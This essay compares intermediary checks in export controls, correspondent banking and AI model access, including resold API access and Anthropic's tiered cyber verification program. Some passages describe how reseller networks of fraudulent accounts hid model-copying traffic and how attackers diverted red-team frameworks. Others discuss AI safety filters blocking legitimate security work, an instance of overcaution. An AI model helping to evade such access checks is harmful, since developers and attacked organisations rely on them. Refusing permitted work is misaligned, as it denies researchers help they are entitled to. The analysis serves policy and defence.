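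A lease is weak evidence of capacity because two cooperating parties can write one. Electricity use is much harder to fake. If an eight-chip server costs about $300,000 and draws about 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys roughly 8,300 servers, which need about 83 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The estimate is rough because prices and models vary, but a company running even a quarter of those servers would have a very large electricity bill. With the customer's consent, an auditor could have asked the power company for usage figures.

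The defendants and their associates also allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Supermicro's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports a further allegation that Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, when the real servers were already in China.

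An inspector at that warehouse could have found the right address, the right boxes and the right serial numbers. Checking serial numbers is therefore much less reliable than it sounds if the number is only on a sticker. A better check would have been to choose a few servers at random and ask Company-1 to switch them on, because a replica won't start and a working chip can report an identifier stored in its hardware. But this takes time, equipment and some technical knowledge, which is a lot to ask of traveling agents on a tight schedule.

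The case also shows that a supplier's own review may find little when insiders are helping the customer. In 2024 a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion. According to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026), the timing in court records indicates that the alleged scheme was already under way. If one transaction in ten had involved diversion, a reviewer who could recognize every case would still have found none in a random sample of 11 about 31 percent of the time (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). A reviewer who relied on the customer's false papers would have missed diversion more often.

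Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027. Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the diversion happened, but it does not establish what Liaw knew.

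Supermicro is not a defendant. In a letter to stakeholders, Supermicro (2026) said it appeared to be a victim of schemes that had deceived federal authorities and its compliance team. In August, it announced that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the alleged smuggling. The company had also disciplined some employees in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some of them. However, a federal grand jury had subpoenaed the company in June, and Taiwanese authorities had detained four of its employees for questioning in July.

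On December 8, prosecutors announced a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom they also describe as a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports that Shao allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed and used companies he controlled as a front. If so, at least two layers of intermediaries, Shao's companies and Megaspeed, separated the supplier from the end users in China.

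Nvidia had reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer. According to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive broke the law. A company without revenue that buys expensive chips must be using somebody else's money. Many honest startups have no revenue either, but the seller should at least find out whose money it is. A cloud company is an especially good cover for diversion because it has a legitimate reason to buy far more chips than it could use itself.

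### Goods reaching Russia through third countries

Trade statistics provide broader evidence of diversion than a single prosecution. After the United States and its allies restricted exports to Russia in 2022, their exports of controlled goods to some of Russia's neighbors rose sharply, including American exports of chips to Armenia.

A country's re-exports are better evidence of diversion than a rise in its imports, which can have other causes. Many Russians moved to Armenia after the invasion, including programmers who needed computers, and a small country's imports can multiply from a low base. But according to a BIS document that The New York Times reported on in April 2023, Armenia imported 515 percent more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021, and 212 percent more from the European Union, then exported 97 percent of those products to Russia.

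Some goods apparently never reached the declared country. In May 2023, the Financial Times compared EU export records with the import records of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. EU companies had declared about $2 billion of controlled goods for those countries, but only about half appeared in the import records. Trade records never match perfectly, because countries may classify a product differently or record it in a different month, but those errors are unlikely to account for a gap of about $1 billion on their own. A truck bound for Kazakhstan can unload while crossing Russia, and an end-use check at the Kazakh buyer's address would come too late to prevent it.

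In January 2024, researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and an international sanctions working group estimated that Russia had imported about $8.8 billion of goods important to its weapons in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent below the level before the full-scale invasion. The total includes goods made in China and elsewhere that were never under Western control, so it is not a measure of diversion. It shows, however, that refusing direct sales did not keep most of these goods out of Russia.

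A trader who loses one front company can register another in a few days, while an investigation into exports to Russia or Belarus generally takes four to five years. Commerce OIG counted 290 such cases that BIS opened during fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which only seven had closed. Officials have a better chance of keeping up if they look for suspicious routes and products as well as company names.

### Correspondent banking

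Banks have to rely on intermediaries because no bank has branches everywhere. Suppose a furniture maker in Kazakhstan wants to pay an American timber company in dollars. Its bank has no branch in the United States but has an account at a bank in New York. The New York bank takes the money from that account and sends it to the timber company's bank. This service is called *correspondent banking*. The New York bank's customer is the Kazakh bank, whose customer is the furniture maker.

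The New York bank receives a payment message, which should contain the furniture maker's name, the amount and the recipient. It can check the names against sanctions lists. But it has not met the furniture maker, verified its owners or asked how much furniture it sells, so it depends on the Kazakh bank to have done so. Danske Bank's American correspondents relied on its Estonian branch in the same way.

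If a smaller bank has an account at the Kazakh bank, the smaller bank's customers may also send payments through the Kazakh bank's account in New York. The smaller bank's use of that account is called *nesting*. The New York bank may not know that the smaller bank exists, although the payment messages may contain clues.

International rules require a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks, to find out whether each of those banks is competent and honest. It must consider the other bank's business, reputation, supervision and anti-money-laundering controls, and its senior managers must approve the relationship. It does not have to repeat the full identity check on each of the other bank's customers. The Financial Action Task Force clarified this in 2016 because some banks had thought otherwise and were closing correspondent accounts.

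Much of this information comes from a questionnaire. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes a standard one with more than 100 questions. Its topics include the bank's owners, its customers, how it monitors payments and whether other banks use its accounts. A standard form saves a bank from answering slightly different questions from dozens of correspondents. But a badly run bank may describe written controls that it doesn't follow, and a dishonest one can lie.

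Under US law, a US bank that holds accounts for certain higher-risk foreign banks, such as those with offshore licenses, must find out whether those banks provide accounts to other foreign banks that use the US account. If they do, the US bank must take reasonable steps to assess and reduce the risk, including identifying the nested banks where appropriate. These rules limit hidden nesting without banning all nested accounts, which smaller banks may need to reach the dollar system.

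The other protection is a ban on serving *shell banks*. Broadly, a shell bank has no physical presence in any country and does not belong to a properly supervised banking group. A bank has a physical presence if it has at least one full-time employee and keeps operating records at a fixed address where a banking authority can inspect it. A US bank must also take reasonable steps to prevent a foreign bank from using its account to serve a shell bank indirectly. The US bank can rely on a certificate from the foreign bank, renewed every three years, unless it has reason to doubt the certificate.

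The shell-bank ban is useful because it excludes any bank that no authority can inspect, without requiring anyone to judge intentions. But this is only a minimum, because an intermediary can have branches, employees and a regulator and still do its checks badly.

The best-known example involved an HSBC subsidiary. According to Justice Department records from 2012, HSBC's American bank treated Mexico as low-risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. It also failed to carry out proper due diligence on other parts of the HSBC group. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. As at TD Bank, the criminal money was a tiny part of the unmonitored total. Staff should have found it easier to learn about the Mexican bank than about an unrelated one, because both banks belonged to the same group, but they apparently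 relied on the shared name instead of checking.

### Resold AI access and networks of false accounts

Access to an AI model is easier to resell than a server because no hardware has to cross a border. Someone with an account can send other people's questions through it and return the answers. The developer sees the account holder's name, but the people who wrote the questions deal only with the reseller. Many companies do this legitimately when they build a product on a model. Illicit resellers serve people the developer does not allow, or hide that they are reselling.

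Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026, that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed attackers' lower costs and greater speed largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks are software that lets an AI model carry out an attack using ordinary hacking tools. Developers originally designed them for red teams, so the attackers had diverted the framework and, in some cases, the model too.

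The NCSC's wording covers both resold access to hosted models and open models that anyone can download. Better customer checks could make resold access harder to buy, but they wouldn't restrict access to open models. The report is therefore good evidence that illicit resale is contributing to real attacks, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks would stop if developers eliminated it. The agency also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability from their tools.

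Resale has also helped companies copy models. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 copied exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily send that many requests, so most of the accounts may not have looked unusual individually.

One of the resale services the laboratories used ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to find, and when Anthropic closed one account, another could replace it.

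OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also described networks of unauthorized resellers. The memo focused on methods and gave no total comparable to Anthropic's.

Both companies compete with the laboratories they accused, and outsiders cannot check who ran the accounts without the underlying records. The companies' evidence about the volume of requests is stronger, because a developer can count those that reach its own computers. Thousands of the accounts had got past Anthropic's checks, regardless of who ran them.

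These reseller networks used thousands of small customers, each with hardly any file. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, by contrast, Company-1 was one large customer with a detailed file, and people inside the supplier allegedly helped it. An AI developer could therefore investigate all its largest customers properly and still miss a reseller. Linking related accounts and limiting how many accounts one identity document can verify are more useful against such a network than looking more closely at any single customer.

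### How Anthropic treats client-facing products

Anthropic has separate rules for customers in its Cyber Verification Program who want to use their special access on behalf of clients. Approval covers security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. If the organization wants to run the model on a client's systems, or let clients use something it has built on the model, it must apply separately for each service or product. The October 2026 version of the rules distinguishes these arrangements by how directly the client can use the model.

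| Arrangement | What the client can do | What Anthropic can see of the final user | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work, such as a report or patched code, but never prompt the model or see its raw output | Requests from the security firm's staff, which may mention the client | Applications open |
| Constrained product | Use a tool such as a scanner, but not direct the model or see its raw output | The tool's requests, but not necessarily who started them | Expressions of interest only |
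| Unconstrained product | Give the model instructions or read its responses as written, for example | The client's questions or the model's answers, possibly without the client's name | Expressions of interest only |

The third column is an inference from how the services work, and a product maker could choose to send Anthropic more information about its clients.

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to look for flaws in its appointment system. In a managed service, only the firm's staff use Claude, and they write the report. With a constrained product, a hospital employee might press a button to start a scan and then read a standardized list of results. With an unconstrained product, the employee could type any question and read Claude's answer. The employee is then in effect using Claude directly, though Anthropic has vetted only the firm.

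To offer a managed service, a firm must describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It must also confirm six security commitments, name a company officer who signs off, and accept an additional agreement. It cannot serve clients through the service until Anthropic approves it. The published application steps do not mention a list of clients.

The managed-service rules prevent clients from using the model for other purposes, but the finished report could also be dangerous. If the firm believes an impostor who claims to represent the hospital, the impostor receives a list of the hospital's weaknesses without anyone breaking the rule against sharing raw output. The firm still has to confirm who owns the system, and Anthropic depends on the firm to do so, as the New York bank depends on the Kazakh bank.

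Anthropic uses a different method for third-party platforms, such as coding tools that run on Claude. If a platform supports the program, the person or organization using it follows a link, signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and applies there. Anthropic can therefore check the user as well as the platform, but it does not offer Specialized Access, the tier for work on critical systems, through these platforms.

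### Comparing the remedies

A supplier that sells through intermediaries can require them to do the checks, check the end user itself, or limit what they can pass on. All three systems use some version of each approach.

| | Sensitive exports | Banks | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the intermediary check | A data center in China that buys certain chips must vet its own customers | A foreign bank checks its customers, and its correspondent reviews how well it does so | A security firm vets the clients of its managed service |
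| Look through to the end user | The exporter must list some of the chips' remote users | Payment messages name the payer, and US banks may identify nested banks | Users of a coding platform apply to Anthropic themselves |
| Limit what passes on | A license can restrict resale or where the buyer uses the goods | US banks may not serve shell banks, even through another bank | Clients receive a report instead of access to the model |

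Having the intermediary vet its own customers costs the supplier the least and is often the most practical option. A local distributor or security firm speaks its clients' language and may have visited them. However, it earns money from each sale and may be part of the diversion scheme. Company-1, for example, could have filled in any questionnaire about its customers.

A few weak intermediaries can also do disproportionate damage. Suppose an AI developer has 50 resellers, of which 45 stop 90 percent of harmful applicants and five stop none. If 100 harmful applicants each try one reseller at random, about 90 go to careful resellers, which let nine through, and ten go to careless ones, which let all ten through, for a total of 19. But if each refused applicant keeps trying other resellers, all 100 will eventually succeed. The developer then gains little from further improving the 45 careful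 resellers. It needs to find the five careless ones, perhaps by sending resellers test applications that they ought to refuse, and stop supplying them.

Checking end users makes the supplier much less dependent on the intermediary, especially if users prove their identity directly to the supplier. A list compiled by the intermediary is much less useful, because a dishonest intermediary will leave out the customers it wants to hide. Direct checks cost more, though, and resellers can reasonably object that a supplier with their full customer list might sell to those customers itself. An outside verification company could reduce this problem by checking the users and giving the supplier only the results, releasing names if an investigation requires them.

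Limits on what an intermediary can pass on to its clients are most useful when the supplier can't identify the final user. They work better for AI than for hardware, because a developer can let an intermediary use a model without handing over the weights, while a buyer who receives a server has all its capabilities. The developer can also cap the number of requests, which slows down copying of the model but does little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. These limits also make the product less useful to honest clients. A hospital's own engineer, for example, may have follow-up questions that a finished report doesn't answer.

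For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer should check end users directly and impose strict limits, and refuse resale if it can't do both. For ordinary security work, it can reasonably let intermediaries check their own clients, provided it contacts a random sample of those clients itself. The developer's sales staff should not help choose the sample or the auditor, given what prosecutors say happened at Supermicro.

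These remedies work only if the supplier knows it is dealing with an intermediary. The networks that copied Claude did not say they were resellers, and Company-1 allegedly claimed to be the end user. A supplier can find some hidden intermediaries by comparing a customer's use with its stated business. A five-person security firm that sends requests day and night, in a dozen languages and on unrelated subjects, is probably serving someone else.

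## Withdrawal, penalties and the incentives of those who check

When a check uncovers a violation, the authorities can act against both the customer who misused the product and the supplier who let it happen. Cutting off the customer limits further harm, while punishing the supplier affects how carefully it and its competitors check the next customer. Suppliers may barely check if the penalty is too small, and may refuse honest customers to be safe if it is too severe.

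### Cutting off the customer

BIS responds mildly to most export violations. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases. It can also revoke a license or add a buyer to its watch list, though it has often added buyers late.

The strongest civil measure is a *denial order*, which bans a company or person from any transaction covered by the export rules and bans everyone else from such transactions with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page explains that officials can issue a temporary order of up to 180 days without first hearing from the company or person. After certain criminal convictions, an order can last ten years.

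In 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE settled charges of illegally supplying Iran and North Korea, and BIS suspended a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining its employees, and activated the order. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the order in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. The threat of closing a company is powerful, but a government may not want to carry it out when jobs or a trade deal depend on that company.

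A denial order doesn't recover goods already exported, so a smuggled chip in a Chinese data center keeps working. The order has more effect on complicated machinery, because it also forbids others to repair or maintain American equipment that the denied party holds.

When a bank closes an account, the customer can usually take the money elsewhere unless a court or a sanctions order freezes it. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so they can follow the payments.

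An AI developer can withdraw access in stages or all at once. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" a customer's special access, so it could move a red team down to Defense Access while it asks about a worrying session. But any attack code the customer has already received will still work. Keeping a suspect's account open to gather evidence is also riskier for a developer than for a bank, because investigators can often trace a payment later, whereas one more answer might give an attacker what they need. A developer that wants to keep watching a suspect should at least restore the full safeguards first.

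### Fines on exporters

A criminal violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without a criminal trial. In 2025 the maximum for each violation was $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

| Company and year | Illegal sales | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
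| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million | $95 million | 210% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

BIS penalized Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to Manufacturing Dive, this is the largest stand-alone penalty BIS has imposed.

In September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, that it needed a license to sell certain equipment to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The company applied for licenses, but it also moved part of the assembly to South Korea and shipped machines to SMIC from there, believing that this made them foreign products outside the export rules. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company's trade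 staff had relied on a test from customs law that appears nowhere in the export rules.

BIS treated this as a mistake about the law, but the prospect of losing a major customer probably made the company more willing to accept a convenient reading of the rules. It stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in sales of these machines, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. Its computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block when a shipment passed their checklist.

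Besides paying the fine, Applied Materials must complete two audits, and it risks a three-year denial order if it doesn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) adds that the responsible compliance staff and senior executives no longer work at the company.

Cadence's employees had a more direct incentive. The company sold to the Chinese military university through an alias for years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Staff involved in the sales earned commissions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, while the company paid the fines. The head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters. Employees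 also hid the real customer from Cadence's own compliance staff.

The German technology company Bosch paid a penalty of only half the value of its sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). Bosch had cooperated with the government, and Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* describes it as the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. Such leniency encourages companies to hand over evidence that investigators might never find, but it also makes the original violation cheaper.

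BIS's annual penalty totals mainly reflect whether it finished a very large case that year. It counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024, but 2024 was an unusually quiet year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put civil penalties for fiscal 2023 at $303.4 million, nearly all of it from Seagate. Cadence accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that the bureau had already doubled the 2025 civil total (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The Applied Materials penalty alone would have been enough to do that.

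Most fines are much smaller. Kharon (2026) lists three others from early 2026, each about $1.5 million. One was imposed on Coastal PVA Technology, a California supplier that had no formal export compliance policy and said it hadn't known the sales were illegal. A larger fine would not have deterred a company that did not know the rule. Training might have helped, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose.

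BIS wants higher limits on fines. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), its assistant secretary for enforcement, told Congress that the present fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" and compared the limit of about $374,000 with about $1.2 million for illegal arms exports. The difference matters mainly for small sales, because a fine can already reach twice the value of the transaction, which is more than $1.2 million for sales above $600,000.

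A bill would raise the maximum fine for export-control violations to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 44 to 0 in favor. The committee also backed rewards for whistleblowers, 43 to 1, and a ten-year limit for bringing cases, 44 to 0. Congress had not yet passed the higher fines in September.

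### When careless checking pays

Suppose an exporter makes 100 sales a year, each worth $1 million and earning $300,000 in profit. Two of the buyers plan to divert the goods. Thorough checks would stop both sales but cost $500,000 a year. An exporter that skips the checks saves the $500,000 and keeps $600,000 in profit from the two bad sales, a gain of $1.1 million.

If BIS fines the exporter twice the value of each diverted sale it detects, the expected fine is:

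2 × chance of detection × $2 million

This is less than $1.1 million whenever the chance of detection is below 27.5 percent. Other fines give other thresholds:

| Fine for each detected sale | Careless checking pays if the chance of detection is |
|---|---|
| Half the value, as Bosch paid | Anything, even 100% |
| Twice the value, the present limit for large sales | Below 27.5% |
| Four times the value, as in the bill | Below about 14% |

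Delayed penalties make carelessness more attractive. Applied Materials shipped its machines in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026, and Cadence's illegal sales began ten years before its fine. If an exporter can earn 8 percent a year on its money, a $2 million fine five years away costs it about $1.36 million in today's terms. This raises the threshold from 27.5 percent to about 40 percent.

Nobody knows the real chance of detection. In the earlier calculation, a single diverted shipment had only about a 1 percent chance of an end-use check, even with good targeting. Tips, customs inspections and intelligence raise the chance of detection, but if the total were only 1 percent, the fine would have to be 55 times the value of the sale to make careful checking worthwhile. Legislatures are unlikely to set fines that high. Raising the chance of detection is more promising, and an employee who sees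 an email about using an alias is much better placed to detect a violation than an officer who visits a warehouse. The whistleblower bill may therefore do more good than the bill on fines. Kessler has also asked for money to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669.

The example leaves out legal bills, damaged reputations, the possible loss of export privileges altogether, and prison. Courts imposed 2,668 months of imprisonment in BIS cases in fiscal 2025. A manager who wouldn't personally pay a corporate fine may worry a great deal about prison. These risks, along with ordinary honesty, help explain why many exporters check properly even when doing so looks unprofitable on a narrow calculation.

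### Bank penalties

The largest bank penalties are far bigger.

| Bank and year | Approximate US penalties | Main misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | $9 billion | Moving money for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba |
| TD Bank, 2024 | $3.1 billion | Inadequate monitoring and a money-laundering conspiracy |
| Danske Bank, 2022 | $2 billion | Deceiving American banks about its Estonian customers |
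| HSBC, 2012 | $1.9 billion | Inadequate laundering controls and sanctions violations |

BNP Paribas's penalty was about 30 times Seagate's. TD Bank's was more than four times the $670 million that the three known laundering networks moved through the bank. An export fine depends largely on the value of particular sales, while a bank fine can reflect years of neglect that involved very little criminal money.

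Bank supervisors can also order a bank to repair its controls and accept an independent monitor. They also barred TD Bank's two American banks from holding more than $434 billion in assets between them. This growth limit suits a company that saved money on compliance while expanding. The bank keeps losing business until the supervisor is satisfied, whereas a fine ends once the bank pays it. But shareholders bear the loss, as they do with a fine. In 2012, prosecutors charged no individual over HSBC's failures.

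### Honest customers whom banks refuse

A bank that fears a penalty can drop whole groups of customers without examining each one, a practice known as *de-risking*. A small charity that sends money to Syria might earn the bank a few hundred dollars a year, less than the cost of investigating one of its transfers. Closing the account is the cheapest option, even if everyone at the bank believes the charity is honest.

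Some of the best evidence comes from charities. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofits, two-thirds of American nonprofits that worked abroad reported trouble with banks. Delays were much more common than outright exclusion. Delayed transfers affected 37 percent of them, while about 10 percent had been unable to open an account and 6 percent had lost one. A delay can still do serious harm if the money was meant for food or medicine.

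When banks withdraw services, migrants are affected through the companies that send their wages home. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28 percent of these companies and 45 percent of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80 percent of banks near the southwestern US border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk.

Whole countries can lose banking connections too. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew most from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. This is partly the purpose of the rules, but an honest furniture maker in such a country loses its connection along with the money launderers.

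This evidence does not give a rate of false refusal, because the researchers did not investigate which rejected customers were honest. Penalties are also only one cause of withdrawal, and the US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor. But the two are hard to separate, since expensive checks are one reason small accounts are unprofitable.

Some governments limit providers' freedom to refuse or drop customers. People who live legally in the EU have a right to a basic payment account, unless opening one would break anti-money-laundering rules. In Britain, a provider must generally give 90 days' notice and a reason before it closes an account, if the contract was made since April 2026. Americans have no comparable general right.

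### Which researchers AI vetting would refuse

Refusal can hinder a security researcher's work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". The published rules settle some applications before anyone considers the applicant's character.

| Applicant | Best likely result at Anthropic |
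|---|---|
| Independent bug hunter with a paid plan and a public record | Defense Access, because the higher tiers are for organizations |
| Two-person testing firm, six months old, with no accreditation or CVE credit | Defense Access, because the firm is too new for the Red Team route open to it |
| Established German testing firm with accreditation | Red Team Access; Specialized Access would also involve the US government |
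| Honest researcher living in China | None, because Anthropic does not offer its products there |
| Skilled researcher who works under a pseudonym and won't show ID | None |

OpenAI's rules would produce similar results for independent researchers, since Daybreak Red is almost entirely for organizations.

*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), by a German security blogger, describes a successful application from September 2026, shortly before Anthropic introduced the tiers. Claude's filters had interrupted work that van de Meer did not consider offensive. The evidence for the application included public profiles and the blog. Van de Meer still supported the restriction.

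So Anthropic doesn't automatically refuse small, foreign or independent researchers. But van de Meer's blog dates from 2003, and an applicant with two decades of public work is easy to approve. A talented student in Lagos with no publications would be a much harder case, and the approval of one German applicant is little evidence of how Anthropic would treat that student. Anthropic's program page doesn't give a refusal rate.

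Excluding individuals from the higher tiers probably causes the most false refusals among experienced people. Anthropic excludes them because an organization can run background checks and have somebody approve each test. But an independent researcher whose client has confirmed the work may be just as safe as an employee.

Applicants refused by AI developers have few ways to appeal. Anthropic lets them reapply, but its program page describes no appeal to a different reviewer, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check. Exporters have more recourse. BIS must tell them why it intends to deny a license, give them 20 days to respond, and let them appeal a final denial to a senior official. AI developers reasonably worry that detailed explanations would teach impostors what to fake, but a message such as "we could not reach the client you named" would greatly help an honest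 applicant while revealing very little to an impostor.

### Who pays for a wrong approval

No American law sets a fine specifically for an AI developer that approves the wrong customer, but several general laws could apply. Sanctions law covers AI companies like any other American business, and a company can violate it unintentionally. If Commerce again required a license for foreign users, as it briefly did in June 2026, each unlicensed use might count as an export violation. The maximum fine for a violation is about $374,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is larger, so the $374,000 limit would apply to a $200 subscription. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, so a developer could be fined if it promised customer checks in that framework and did not carry them out.

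A victim could also sue. Suppose Anthropic carelessly approves an impostor, who uses Claude to break into a hospital's computer systems. The hospital would have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty of care and that the approval caused the damage. Anthropic could reply that a criminal made an independent choice and might have succeeded anyway. The contract between Anthropic and the impostor would not help much, because the hospital never signed it. Such contracts usually make the customer responsible for misuse, but that is of little use when the customer is a criminal using a false name.

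The case for bank-style liability is that a developer saves money by checking customers carelessly, while others bear the harm. A customer who pays $200 a month brings in $2,400 a year. A thorough review that costs $1,000 would use up much of that revenue, while a successful attack could cost a hospital millions. Developers have some reason to protect their reputations by being careful, especially with their most dangerous models, but an attack damages a developer's reputation only if someone traces it back to the model.

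The best argument against liability is the experience of banks. If a developer is liable for wrong approvals but not for wrong refusals, its safest policy is to refuse almost everyone. It might even close its vetted program, since most of its revenue comes from ordinary users. Hospitals would then have fewer testers with good tools. Courts would also judge approvals in hindsight, and developers would lack the detailed rules and regular examinations from which banks learn what an adequate check involves.

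On balance, lawmakers should punish careless checking but not honest mistakes. A developer should face a substantial fine if it skips checks it said it would make, ignores clear red flags or leaves a customer's access in place after confirming misuse. It should have a defense if a skilled impostor deceived it despite reasonable checks. For repeated failures, a regulator could borrow from the TD Bank case and stop the developer from adding customers to its most dangerous tier until it fixes its checks.

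Banks already face penalties mainly for inadequate compliance programs, yet they still refuse too many people. An AI developer should therefore also have to publish its refusal rates and let an outside reviewer reconsider a random sample of refusals. If the reviewer kept finding legitimate researchers among them, the developer would have to justify its refusals as well as its approvals.

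## How often the checks are evaded, and what refused customers can get elsewhere

A regulator could punish careless checking more fairly if it knew what share of harmful customers each supplier let through. No export agency, bank or AI developer knows this about its own checks. Even a supplier that knew this share could not tell how much harm its checks prevent, because a refused customer may get something similar elsewhere.

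### Why nobody knows the evasion rate

The evasion rate is the number of people who get past a check for a harmful purpose, divided by the number who try. Both numbers are unknown because a successful impostor looks like any other customer, so suppliers can count only the people they catch.

Deterrence also makes the number of customers caught hard to interpret. Launderers may avoid a bank known for strict checks and apply to a careless one instead. The careless bank might then catch more launderers because many more apply, and a regulator who ranked the banks by that number would place it above the strict one.

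In fiscal year 2025, 27 percent of the arms-export checks that the State Department closed had unfavorable results. This doesn't show how often foreign buyers divert weapons, because officials pick buyers who already look suspicious, and the most common reason for an unfavorable result was a refusal to cooperate.

Suppose there are 10,000 foreign buyers and officials check 350 of them. A check exposes a diverter half the time, and another 65 buyers get bad results for other reasons, such as missing records. Two very different situations would produce the same rate:

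| | Diversion is rare | Diversion is common |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who divert goods | 100 (1%) | 1,700 (17%) |
| How well officials choose whom to check | Very well | No better than chance |
| Diverters among the 350 buyers checked | 60 | About 60 |
| Diverters exposed | 30 | About 30 |
| Other bad results | 65 | 65 |
| Unfavorable rate | 27% | 27% |

Random checks would distinguish these situations, because 350 buyers chosen at random would include only three or four diverters in the first and about 60 in the second. Officials who can make only a few visits reasonably prefer to check suspicious buyers, but their results then depend heavily on which buyers they choose. That may help explain why, in figures from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the unfavorable rate fell in a year from 41.4 to 22 percent in Europe and from 40 to 10 percent in sub-Saharan Africa.

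A supplier with two separate ways of finding offenders can roughly estimate how many it misses, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose an AI developer's software finds 60 misusers, and victims and police identify 40, including 12 the software also found. The software therefore caught 30 percent of those 40. If it catches 30 percent of all misusers, there are about 200, and neither source has found 112 of them. The method assumes that the two sources are independent. But a clumsy misuser is more likely both to trip the software and to be noticed by a victim, so the true total would probably be higher than 200.

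### Estimates of laundered money

The best-known estimate for banking comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. In 2011 it combined earlier studies of drug trafficking and other crimes and estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 percent of the world economy, with a range of 2.1 to 4 percent. It also estimated that governments seized or froze much less than 1 percent of the money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2 percent.

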